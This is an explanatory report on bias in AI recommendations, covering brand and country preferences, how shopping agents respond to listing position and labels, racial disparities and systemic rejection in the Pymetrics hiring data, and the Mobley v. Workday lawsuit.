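Naming the buyer's country in the prompt often reversed the preference for global brands. With the country named and a global and a local brand costing the same, GPT-4o chose the local one 75% of the time, Mistral 76% and Llama 85%. Gemma still chose the global brand 77% of the time, as did GPT-4o 98% of the time for electronics. This supports the idea that American brands lead partly because prompts omit the user's country.

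In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate places around the world, rather than products, on qualities such as the attractiveness, intelligence and morality of their residents. Poorer places, including most of Africa, got lower ratings. The ratings had a correlation of up to 0.70 with infant survival, a proxy for living conditions. GPT-4 Turbo was much less biased than Gemini Pro. An assistant that recommends a city, a university or a craft maker may draw on the same associations, though the study does not show that these stereotypes affect shopping advice.

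### Which baseline would settle the question

An American lead could have several causes, and each needs a different test.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| English-language question | Ask in the main language of the user's country, from the same location | The lead shrinks |
| Market share | Compare answers with sales in the user's country | The two match |
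| Quality | Compare answers with independent product tests | Recommended brands score higher |
| Missing information | Give the model reviews of foreign products | The lead shrinks |
| Preference for the country itself | Change only the country of origin on the same listing | The American version wins |

Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) tested whether missing information affected language models' financial forecasts. ChatGPT was more optimistic about Chinese companies than DeepSeek was, and its forecasts were less accurate. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied Chinese news. ChatGPT's apparent preference for foreign companies came from a lack of information.

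The last test in the table, the product version of a name-swap audit, seems to be missing from the research. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) offers a way to run it. The researchers add a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of two matched products, then raise that product's price until the model picks it only half the time. At equal prices, the model chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for each of six such sentences, but the sentences were worth from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. The researchers did not test "Made in Germany" or "Made in Vietnam", but the same method could measure how much those labels are worth.

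There is also little evidence on whether a seller's race or gender affects recommendations. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that recommendations differ with the race and gender of the buyer. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose between Amazon sellers, but compared the sellers on price, ratings and delivery. Neither paper shows whether a shop would lose recommendations because its owner has a Black-sounding or female name. The résumé audits are a poor guide to this, since their results change with the model and the form of the question.

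A better standard of fairness than market share is a ranking of the products the user can buy, based on independent tests for the need the user described. Such tests do not exist for every product, and no test can determine which city is best for a weekend trip. Market share is useful for describing what a model does, but a model that copied it would keep today's leaders in place. Recommending equal numbers of brands from each continent makes even less sense when one continent hardly makes the product.

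### Who loses

Exporters are at a disadvantage if the companies an assistant names depend on the language of the question. An Estonian software company may appear whenever Estonians ask in Estonian, but its potential customers abroad ask in other languages. Żatuchin expected Estonian accounting products to appear in English answers, because their makers sell to foreign entrepreneurs and publish material in English, but none of them appeared.

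New companies can win on quality, but only if the listing shows the difference and the model sees it. They can also win with false claims. In Chu and Hou's experiments, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20% when one invented brand claimed a successful clinical trial. It recovered to 94% when all nine invented brands made such claims. Whenever only some invented brands made the claim, those with plain descriptions got none of the 1,414 recommendations. An honest newcomer could therefore lose to dishonest rivals as well as to the market leader.

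Poorer regions were almost absent from the ChoiceEval results. Across the eight topics with regional counts, no company, university or city from Africa or South America appeared often enough to be included. For laptops and electric cars, this is partly because the large manufacturers are elsewhere. The absence is harder to justify for universities and city trips, because both continents have many worth recommending, and foreign students and tourists bring in money.

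More detailed questions can lead models to name some brands they otherwise omit. The models never named Craftsman when asked simply for a cordless drill, but it appeared in 35% of lists when users described their projects and budget. L.L.Bean rose only from zero to 5%. Both appeared in more than 80% of lists when Malthouse and colleagues used language from the brands' own marketing, so the models had information about both brands but left them out when requests were simple. None of these studies measured lost sales. The losses could be larger when an AI agent makes the purchase, because the buyer may never see the alternatives.

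## What AI shopping agents choose

A shopping agent is an AI system that compares products and buys one on a person's behalf. In 2025, researchers tested three such agents in a mock online shop. A product's place on the page could nearly triple its chance of a sale, and some products never sold at all. One brand's market share fell by about 25 percentage points when a new version of a model replaced the old one. In a September 2026 audit, advice from ChatGPT and Google's assistants was much less stable, and the recommended products often changed when researchers repeated a question.

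### Eight products in a grid

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a shopping site that showed eight products in two rows of four. They used real Amazon products from eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent received a screenshot and an instruction to buy something that would suit a typical person.

The first tests checked whether agents would choose a listing that was better in one respect and otherwise identical to the rest. When one of eight listings had a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it 72% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 29% and GPT-4.1 15%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed. Random choice would fail 87.5% of the time. Newer models generally did better, though Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on this test than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which failed 7% of the time. In similar tests with a lower price,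 agents sometimes passed over the cheapest listing because they dismissed the discount as a display error or preferred the "standard" price.

The main experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each model made just under 4,000 choices. For every choice, the researchers shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and review counts. They also randomly assigned three labels: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the shop) and a warning that few items remained. In a real shop, better products may rank higher and earn more endorsements, so the researchers needed random assignment to isolate the effects of position and labels.

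### What a place in the top row is worth

The researchers analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score, U:

U = position + labels + a·ln(price) + b·rating + c·ln(reviews) + the product's own appeal

The chance that the agent buys a product is e^U for that product divided by the sum of e^U for all eight products. Anything that adds to a product's U therefore multiplies its odds of a sale (the chance of a sale divided by the chance of no sale).

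For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top adds 1.224 to its log-odds of being chosen, which multiplies the odds by about 3.4 (e^1.224). If the product had a 10% chance in the bottom row, its odds would rise from 0.111 (0.10 / 0.90) to 0.378, giving it a 27% chance (0.378 / 1.378). The real gain would be slightly larger, because a rival has to move down to make room.

The model can also express this gain as a price. Claude's price coefficient, a, is −1.623, so the price increase that exactly cancels the benefit of the top row is

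e^(1.224 / 1.623) − 1 = 1.13, or 113%

The table gives the same calculation for other changes. A negative number is the price cut a seller would need to offset a label that makes the agent less likely to choose the product.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
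| Rating 0.1 stars higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |
| Warning of low stock | −5% | −6% | −15% |

The largest figures are rough. Only about 1% of the random price changes more than doubled a price, so the 113% figure depends on the formula holding at prices the agent was rarely shown.

Position is also worth much less money when the products differ less. Buecheler and colleagues had agents choose between two matched headphones. Being listed first offset a price difference of at most 3.2% for models whose choices depended on price, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for two small models whose choices depended little on price. Across the whole experiment, the agent picked the first product 56% of the time, rising to about 65% when the added sales message had little influence. When the agent worked from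 images, position decided almost every choice.

### Different models, different best places

All three models in the mock shop were more likely to buy products in the top row, but the best column varied by model. Claude bought most often from the two middle columns of that row. Moving a product there from the bottom right corner raised its share of purchases from 4.5% to about five times that, while moving it to the top left corner raised its share half as much. Gemini favoured the third column, and the odds of it buying a product were half as high in the second column as in the fourth.

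The agents still favoured certain positions when they received a plain text list instead of a screenshot, so the page's layout does not fully explain these preferences. With the text list, Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini the third. If a shop sells its top position to advertisers, the value of that position would therefore depend on which agent is shopping.

Telling the agents to disregard position and judge only the products made no significant difference to Claude or GPT-4.1. It reduced Gemini's preference for the top row from 1.9 to 1.5 times the odds, but strengthened its preference for the third column. When the researchers also told the agents to prioritise price, the price coefficients grew three- to sixfold and the "Overall Pick" label lost much of its value, but position still mattered. A buyer can therefore tell an agent to look for a bargain, but can't rely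 on it to ignore where products appear on the page. In hiring, too, instructions against bias often failed to remove it.

### Advertising and endorsements

A "Sponsored" label cut a product's chance of a sale from 10% to between 8% and 9% when AI agents did the shopping. The shop's own endorsement, "Overall Pick", raised the chance from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude and 43% with Gemini.

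Advertising can still help, because an advertiser usually pays for a better position as well as the label. If a product with a 10% chance of being chosen moved to the top row and gained a "Sponsored" label, the two effects combined would raise its chance to about 25% with Claude and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to 11% with Gemini.

The endorsement has more serious consequences for fairness. An agent that follows a real label may serve the buyer well if the label reflects few returns or satisfied customers. But the agents here followed a label that was assigned at random, so a shop that gave the label to its own brand could take a large share of sales from equally good rivals. Those rivals can lower their prices or improve their products, but they have no control over who gets the label.

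### Products that never sell, and sales that move overnight

Each AI model concentrated its purchases on a few products and never bought some of the others. In a test that changed only the products' positions, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 3,933 choices among eight products, which should give about 31,500 records, one for each product in each choice. The published statistical model used 15,723, almost exactly half. This type of statistical model has to leave out products with no sales, so Gemini probably never bought about 32 of the 64 products. When prices, ratings and labels varied too, the same calculation gives about 13 unsold products each for Gemini and GPT-4.1, and about nine for Claude.

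Some of those products may have been worse than their rivals, and the smaller numbers in the second test suggest that the agents would have chosen many of them at a better price or with a better rating. But the agents' preferences changed too much to be a reliable guide to quality. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. The products and prices stayed the same, but the Fitbit Versa's share of fitness watch sales fell by 25 percentage points. The best-selling lamp changed from Torchstar to Sunmory, and the best-selling toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The final version favoured products in the top row, which the preview had slightly disfavoured.

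A model's preferences can also change without a new version name, which makes the change harder for sellers to notice. Gemini's preference for the top row grew measurably between early August and late September 2025 under the same name, while Claude's and GPT-4.1's stayed about the same.

All these models are now old. The team later tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. In a poster on that work, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report that position effects still differed between models and that the "Sponsored" and endorsement labels still had opposite effects. None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026.

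### Listings rewritten for an AI buyer

Sellers who lose sales because of an AI agent's preferences can try to appeal to those preferences. Allouah and colleagues picked one product at random in each category and asked GPT-4.1 to improve its title without inventing features. They also gave GPT-4.1 data on how often the buying agent had chosen each competing product, then repeated the same 200 purchases with the new title.

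The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most of the gain came from a few successes, since only six of the 24 combinations of product and buyer changed by a statistically significant amount. In one of these, a mousepad's share rose 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after its new title described it as large and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" closer to the front. The same title raised the mousepad's share by 5.3 points with Claude and by a statistically insignificant 2.0 with Gemini.

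GPT-4.1 might have been the most responsive buyer because it had written the titles, as with the models that preferred their own résumé summaries, but the margins of error are too wide to tell. The test also included only products that already had some sales, so it doesn't show whether a new title could help a product that the agent never bought. Only one seller at a time rewrote a title. If every seller did, much of the advantage could disappear, and small shops could end up paying for constant rewriting just to keep their place.

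### What shoppers see in ChatGPT and Google

The mock shop isolates causes well but leaves out much of real shopping. The test agent did not scroll, open product pages, read reviews or know anything about its customer. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues instead recorded what people see when they ask for shopping advice. They took 117 questions from logs of real chatbot conversations and sent each three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, whose AI Overviews sometimes appear above the results. They used the public websites without logging in, from Dutch internet addresses.

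ChatGPT sounded much more certain than Google's systems. It expressed a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of answers that named a product or brand, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. It called some product the best in 73% of such answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews.

Despite that confidence, the systems often named different products when asked the same question again. To compare two answers, the researchers divided the number of products that appeared in both by the total number of different products across the two. The average was 0.18 for repeated ChatGPT answers, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews. If each answer listed five products, that would mean roughly one or two shared products for ChatGPT, two for Gemini and three for AI Overviews. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and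 "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question differed about as much as a ChatGPT answer differed from an AI Overview.

The sources varied even more. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5% of the websites they displayed, and in 77% of comparisons they shared none. ChatGPT most often displayed the review sites TechRadar and Tom's Guide, while Reddit appeared in 35% of AI Overviews with sources and YouTube in 30%. A maker whose product isn't reviewed on the sites one assistant uses may therefore be missing from that assistant's answers but prominent in another's. However, the displayed sources don't prove what influenced an answer. When the researchers used OpenAI's API, its interface for software developers, a search returned about 37 pages on average, and the answer cited three.

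Most laboratory tests use such an API, but it was a poor substitute for the public website. When the researchers sent each question to both within a fraction of a second, the two versions of ChatGPT shared only 12% of their websites, and the two versions of Gemini 15%. The website and the API may have used different models, so the access method may not explain the difference. Either way, auditing one is not enough to establish how the other behaves.

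The varied answers in the audit may not contradict the concentrated purchases in the mock shop, because the audit compared whole lists of products and did not report whether the first choice stayed the same. An open web search also offers far more options than the mock shop's page of eight products. If the top recommendation does vary between shoppers, sales will spread across more sellers, but a shopper who asks only once cannot know that another answer was just as likely.

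### People follow position and labels too

Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that human shoppers also trust badges and buy from the top of the page. Their agents' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for people. But they did not run the same test on human shoppers, so they cannot show that agents are more biased than people.

People are also easy to steer in conversation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 participants. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a chatbot that actively promoted randomly chosen e-books got many more people to select them than ordinary search placement did. When participants could keep their book or take a dollar, the researchers found no significant sign that promoted choices were less satisfying. An agent that discounts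 advertising could protect some buyers from this pressure, provided its developer isn't selling the advertisements.

The comparison with people is a good reason not to demand perfect neutrality from agents, but it is a weaker defence of their preference for products in certain positions. A person who stops at the top row saves time, and in most shops the top results are probably better than the rest. An agent that receives all eight products at once has little time to save, and the usual ranking of search results can't explain why Gemini preferred the third item in a list. More importantly, copies of the same model tend to overlook the same products, whereas people's habits differ, so one shopper may notice a product that another overlooks.

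### When a few models choose for millions of buyers

A June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants found that ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25% (Zou, 2026, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*). Separate shopping apps may add little variety, since nearly all the agents examined in the *2025 AI Agent Index* relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

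Suppose 1,000 people want a lamp, and 400 of them would choose lamp B over lamp A. If 580 of the 1,000, with the same mix of tastes, let the same assistant choose and it always picks A, sales of B fall from 400 to 168. If the next version of the assistant always picks B, sales of B rise to 748, even though neither the lamps nor the buyers' tastes have changed. The buyers may lose little if the lamps are almost equally good, but the maker of B could go out of business before the update.

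Real assistants would not be this uniform, because they can take account of a person's budget and past purchases, and different companies' models often disagree. In a September 2026 comparison by the AI newsletter Latent Space, all the leading models surveyed had the same first choice in only 28 of 161 categories. Models also tended to recommend their own developer's coding tools, with some exceptions. Still, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) argues that overlapping training data and similar alignment methods could make AI demand more uniform than human demand, even when the models come from different companies.

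Early sales could also lead to more sales, because sales bring reviews, and in the mock shop doubling a product's reviews offset a price increase of 17% to 37%. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) points out that popularity can also cause practical problems in freight. If every customer's agent picks the same haulier, that haulier cannot carry all the goods, and most customers have to go elsewhere. A rejected seller may find no other buyers, much like a job applicant rejected by a screening system that many employers use.

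For now, the choices of AI shopping agents probably have little effect on most sellers. Requests for product and service recommendations made up about 2% of ChatGPT conversations in a large 2025 study cited by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, and *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* describes shopping through language models as still at an early stage. Allouah and colleagues suggest public dashboards showing how strongly each model responds to position, price, ratings and labels, so that sellers could see when an update had changed what an agent buys. But the dashboards would have to test the services that shoppers actually use, and repeat each test often enough to separate a real change from ordinary variation in answers.

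## Four million job applications screened by one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real job applications, whereas most of the evidence so far comes from experiments with invented résumés or mock shops. One company, Pymetrics, screened all 4.2 million applications, which about 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics scored people on how they played online games and did not use a language model, so the results can't show how a language model treats Black or Asian applicants. But they do show how one vendor's recommendations varied across many real jobs, and what happened to people it screened several times. Both matter for language-model rankers because many employers may come to rely on the same few models.

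### From games to a recommendation

Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and applicants who scored above 0.5 were recommended. About 42% of applications scored too low for a recommendation. Employers made the final decision, but each position drew 2,404 applications on average, so they probably looked closely at few of the applicants who weren't recommended.

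The models never received a name, race or age, and Pymetrics adjusted them to avoid differences between groups. Pymetrics researchers had earlier found no gap large enough to raise legal concern. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled all the applications. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, the rate for Black applicants divided by the rate for white applicants, was 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold.

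### Results for each position

US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately, so the researchers also calculated impact ratios for each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They flagged a position if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions flagged | Group's applications that went to flagged positions | Group's applicants who applied to at least one |
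|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.87% | 30.70% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.74% | 18.53% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.56% | 2.03% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.82% | 1.09% |

The flagged positions made up a tenth of the positions but received a quarter of Black people's applications. The researchers flagged one in six computing and mathematical positions for Black applicants, but only 3% of sales positions. Gender gaps were rare. The researchers flagged 17 positions for women and one for men.

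When the researchers divided the groups by both race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions flagged for their group. Part of this increase may come from the method, which compares each group with the most recommended one. With more groups, the highest rate tends to be higher by chance.

### What the percentages say about individuals

The 25.87% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to flagged positions. It does not mean that a quarter of Black applicants lost a job because of their race, since the models recommended many of these applications. If the models had recommended Black applicants to the flagged positions as often as the most recommended group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have passed. That is 29% of their applications to those positions, or 7.5% of all their applications. For Asian applicants, the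 shortfall was 29,320 applications, or 3.8% of their total. The data do not identify which people would have passed.

Such positions drew applications from 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants. Two summaries from the researchers' own university, Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) and Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), mistakenly give these figures as 26% and 15%, which are the shares of applications. The shares of people are higher because someone who applies to several positions counts if even one of them is flagged.

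A flagged position does not prove illegal discrimination. The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, or of whether the models picked good workers. They also could not tell whether a less discriminatory method would have met the employers' needs as well.

### How pooling can hide a gap

Suppose a vendor screens white and Black applicants for two jobs, with these invented results:

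| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 160 of 200 (80%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Financial analyst | 240 of 600 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 400 of 800 (50%) | 420 of 800 (52.5%) | 1.00 |

Both positions fail the four-fifths rule, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Yet when the two positions are pooled, Black applicants do slightly better than white applicants, because most Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where the pass rate is higher for everyone.

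Pooling can also hide biases in opposite directions. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in an interview in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* that they found roughly this pattern. The published counts suggest that this was not the main pattern, since the researchers flagged 82 positions for Black applicants and only four for white applicants. A simpler explanation is that the many positions with small gaps diluted the large gaps at the others.

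Pymetrics still publishes pooled results. Its *Understanding Your Assessment* contains a July 2025 audit, which the firm BABL AI carried out for New York City's audit rule using 2024 data. Black applicants had the highest selection rate of any group large enough to count, at 59.0%, compared with 57.1% for white applicants and 53.9% for Asian applicants. The summary concludes that the assessments are fair. The models may have improved since 2022, but the audit gives no figures for individual positions, and the invented example shows that there can be a failure at every position even when the pooled ratio is 1.00.

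Fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test individually for gaps affecting Black applicants, and small employers would often have too few applicants to detect even a large gap. Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. The researchers flagged 136 positions for Black applicants before correcting for multiple tests, and 82 after. Auditors therefore need to pool the data to detect small gaps that recur across positions, and also test positions separately to find large gaps at particular jobs.

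### Rejected everywhere

Systemic rejection means that the same person is turned down everywhere because many employers use the same screening system. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person*, had earlier proposed that shared systems could have this effect. Some people will fail everywhere through bad luck alone, so the Pymetrics study first calculated how many to expect if every position decided independently. For one applicant, the chance is

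chance of no recommendation = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

where each s is the share of applicants recommended for one of the k positions that the person applied to. Someone who applied to three positions with rates of 60%, 50% and 70% would have a chance of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6%. The researchers averaged these chances over everyone who had sent the same number of applications, then compared the average with what actually happened.

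Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people applied to ten, so the 4% represents about 21 people. If decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would leave about 3% of people without a recommendation after four applications (0.418⁴) and about 0.02% after ten (0.418¹⁰). These estimates are rough because rejection rates differed between positions, but the observed share of people rejected everywhere was also above the researchers' more exact baseline for every number of applications. Most people in the data (84%) applied only once.

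In some cases the cause was a shared model. Pymetrics used 42 of its models at more than one company, and anyone who applied to two positions with the same model got the same score both times. Most pairs of positions had different models, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, suggests that applicants got the same score whenever two companies used Pymetrics. The different models still used the same record of an applicant's gameplay, which Pymetrics kept for 330 days, so one bad session could count against a person for that long.

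In a further test, the researchers asked Pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and got results for 939 people. Even the least successful person was recommended by 52 models, but finding those models was difficult. When the researchers simulated people applying at random within a plausible range of jobs, based on where similar applicants had applied, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. It would have taken ten if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only got an applicant through the first stage.

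### Would human recruiters have agreed too?

Agreement between screeners is not necessarily a fault. If some applicants are better suited to most of the jobs they want, careful recruiters working separately will also tend to pick the same people.

To see what happens without a shared screener, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the 83,000 invented applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to large US companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. Among invented applicants with four applications, for example, 28.9% heard from no company, compared with an expected 33.3%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra rejections in the Pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralised screening.

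The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, which left employers little to agree on. Real applicants differ much more. The same person also did not apply to several companies, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat résumés with the same first name and a few other shared details as one applicant. A better comparison would follow real people as they apply to several employers that use human recruiters.

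### Causes, limits and the vendor's response

Nobody has established why the gaps arose. Bana guesses that the games measure behaviour that varies with race for other reasons. For example, one game measures appetite for risk by having players inflate balloons, and a person who has lived in poverty may be more cautious. Bana also points out that the models learned from each employer's current staff, who may not have been diverse. The study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

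Only 40% of applicants stated their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected applications. People who state their race may also differ from those who do not. The applicants came from around the world, and the data record a US location for only 16% of them and no country for more than half, so some of the flagged positions may fall outside US law. The researchers do not know how each employer used the recommendations. A vendor that screens résumés could produce different results.

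Harver, which now owns Pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment, and Marketplace could not reach Pymetrics either, according to its report *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*. Pymetrics had supplied the data voluntarily. Its agreement with the researchers gave it 30 days to review the paper and remove confidential information, but did not let it block the findings. Few other vendors have allowed such access, and the researchers worry that their results will make others less willing to allow it.

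Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants through the first stage regardless of their scores, then see how they do. This would show whether a screener rejects people who would have succeeded.

### Do different language models reject the same people?

Language models could make systemic rejection less likely than the Pymetrics system did, because employers can write different prompts and job descriptions, and applicants can rewrite their résumés. Pymetrics applicants could not replay the games for 330 days. However, one language model can serve far more employers than a single hiring vendor can, and models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

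Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so human students would probably also agree more often than chance. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies, so models may become less varied as they improve.

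Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés, and used the ratings to simulate employers filling the same kind of job. Each simulated employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If they all used the same model, 75% would get none. When the employers used different models, about 20% got none. Some of those people had résumés that were poor matches for the job.

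In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested whether training after the base stage, including alignment, makes models agree more. They compared base and trained versions of ten open models from ten developers. Each model chose repeatedly between two invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked them less than half the time. If each model's preference were a coin toss, about 1% of candidates would be excluded. The base models excluded 5.6% of candidates, and the trained models excluded 17.3%.

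Much of the added agreement probably reflects better judgement. How well a candidate matched the job explained 16.5% of the variation in the trained models' choices, up from 9.3% in the base models. But when the researchers gave the same profiles different names and graduation dates, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups. Age mattered most, with the trained models excluding 20.1% of candidates whose graduation dates implied an age of 45 to 58 and 14.5% of those whose dates implied an age of 22 to 35. An earlier graduation date with the same work history could also suggest slower career progress, so the models may not have been reacting to age alone.

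The ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, and the candidates' profiles were much shorter than real résumés. Neither study includes the leading models of late 2026 or follows real applicants. The studies make systemic rejection by language models plausible, but how often it happens is unknown.

### If the number of jobs is fixed

A shared screener does not necessarily leave more people without work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if three people compete for two jobs, one will miss out however the employers choose. When both employers use the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate and the second the runner-up, so a candidate rejected by one employer can still be hired by the other. A shared system changes who goes without a job, and they argue that it may also make discrimination easier to find and correct.

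Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer hired one person, and found that applicants benefited in some ways when employers all used the same model. The people who got jobs tended to get ones they preferred, because the top candidates could choose among several offers. Sending many applications also mattered less. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random. This helps people who lack the time to apply widely. But of the language-model arrangements, sharing one model was the worst at getting the best-qualified people hired.

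The fixed-jobs argument is convincing about how many people are out of work, but less so about how long each of them stays out of work. A person underrated by one employer may do better with the next if the two use different screeners, whereas a shared screener can repeat the same mistake in each round of applications. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that long unemployment can damage people's health and make later interviews less likely.

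## The lawsuit against Workday

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday, which sells human-resources systems to other companies, and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. *Mobley v. Workday* is now a leading US test of whether a vendor can be liable when its software helps screen out applicants. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco has ruled that it can be. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, and the rulings do not establish whether the software uses a language model.

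### One man's rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, one of the historically Black colleges that Karvonen and Marks used to signal race. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job that he says matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Some employers also required personality tests, which he says put people with depression at a disadvantage.

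Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. Lin found that one person's experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, and that it was unclear whose use of the tools was allegedly discriminatory, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). Mobley then added details about the jobs and rejections, and in July Lin allowed part of the case to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim.

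The facts would be weak evidence at a trial. Without discrimination, an applicant with a 2% chance of an interview each time would still get 100 rejections in a row about 13% of the time. With a 5% chance, this would happen about 0.6% of the time. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that a computer made the decision, but it may have been applying a simple rule the employer had set, such as requiring a licence.

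### When a vendor counts as an employer

Mobley sued under three federal laws: Title VII, which covers race and sex; the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over; and the Americans with Disabilities Act. All three apply to employers and employment agencies, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor, not an employer or an employment agency.

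The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent. If employers hand over a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants, whoever performs it must also obey the discrimination laws, whether a person or a program does the work.

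Lin contrasted Workday's tools, which allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others, with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet is not liable, because its product took no part in deciding whom to hire.

She also described a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the design to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable. A preference that a language model picked up in training is a harder case, because the vendor may not know about it either.

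The ruling leaves open whether the developer of a general chat model is liable when an employer writes its own prompt to screen applicants. Unlike a spreadsheet, the model helps judge the applicants, but its developer may never have agreed to screen anyone. Some federal appeals courts have held outside agents liable, including a benefits administrator whose tables led to lower pensions for women. When Lin ruled, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, had not decided whether outside agents can be held liable.

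### Proving disparate impact

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, which does not require intent. The applicants must show a significant disparity, identify the practice they blame and prove that it caused the disparity.

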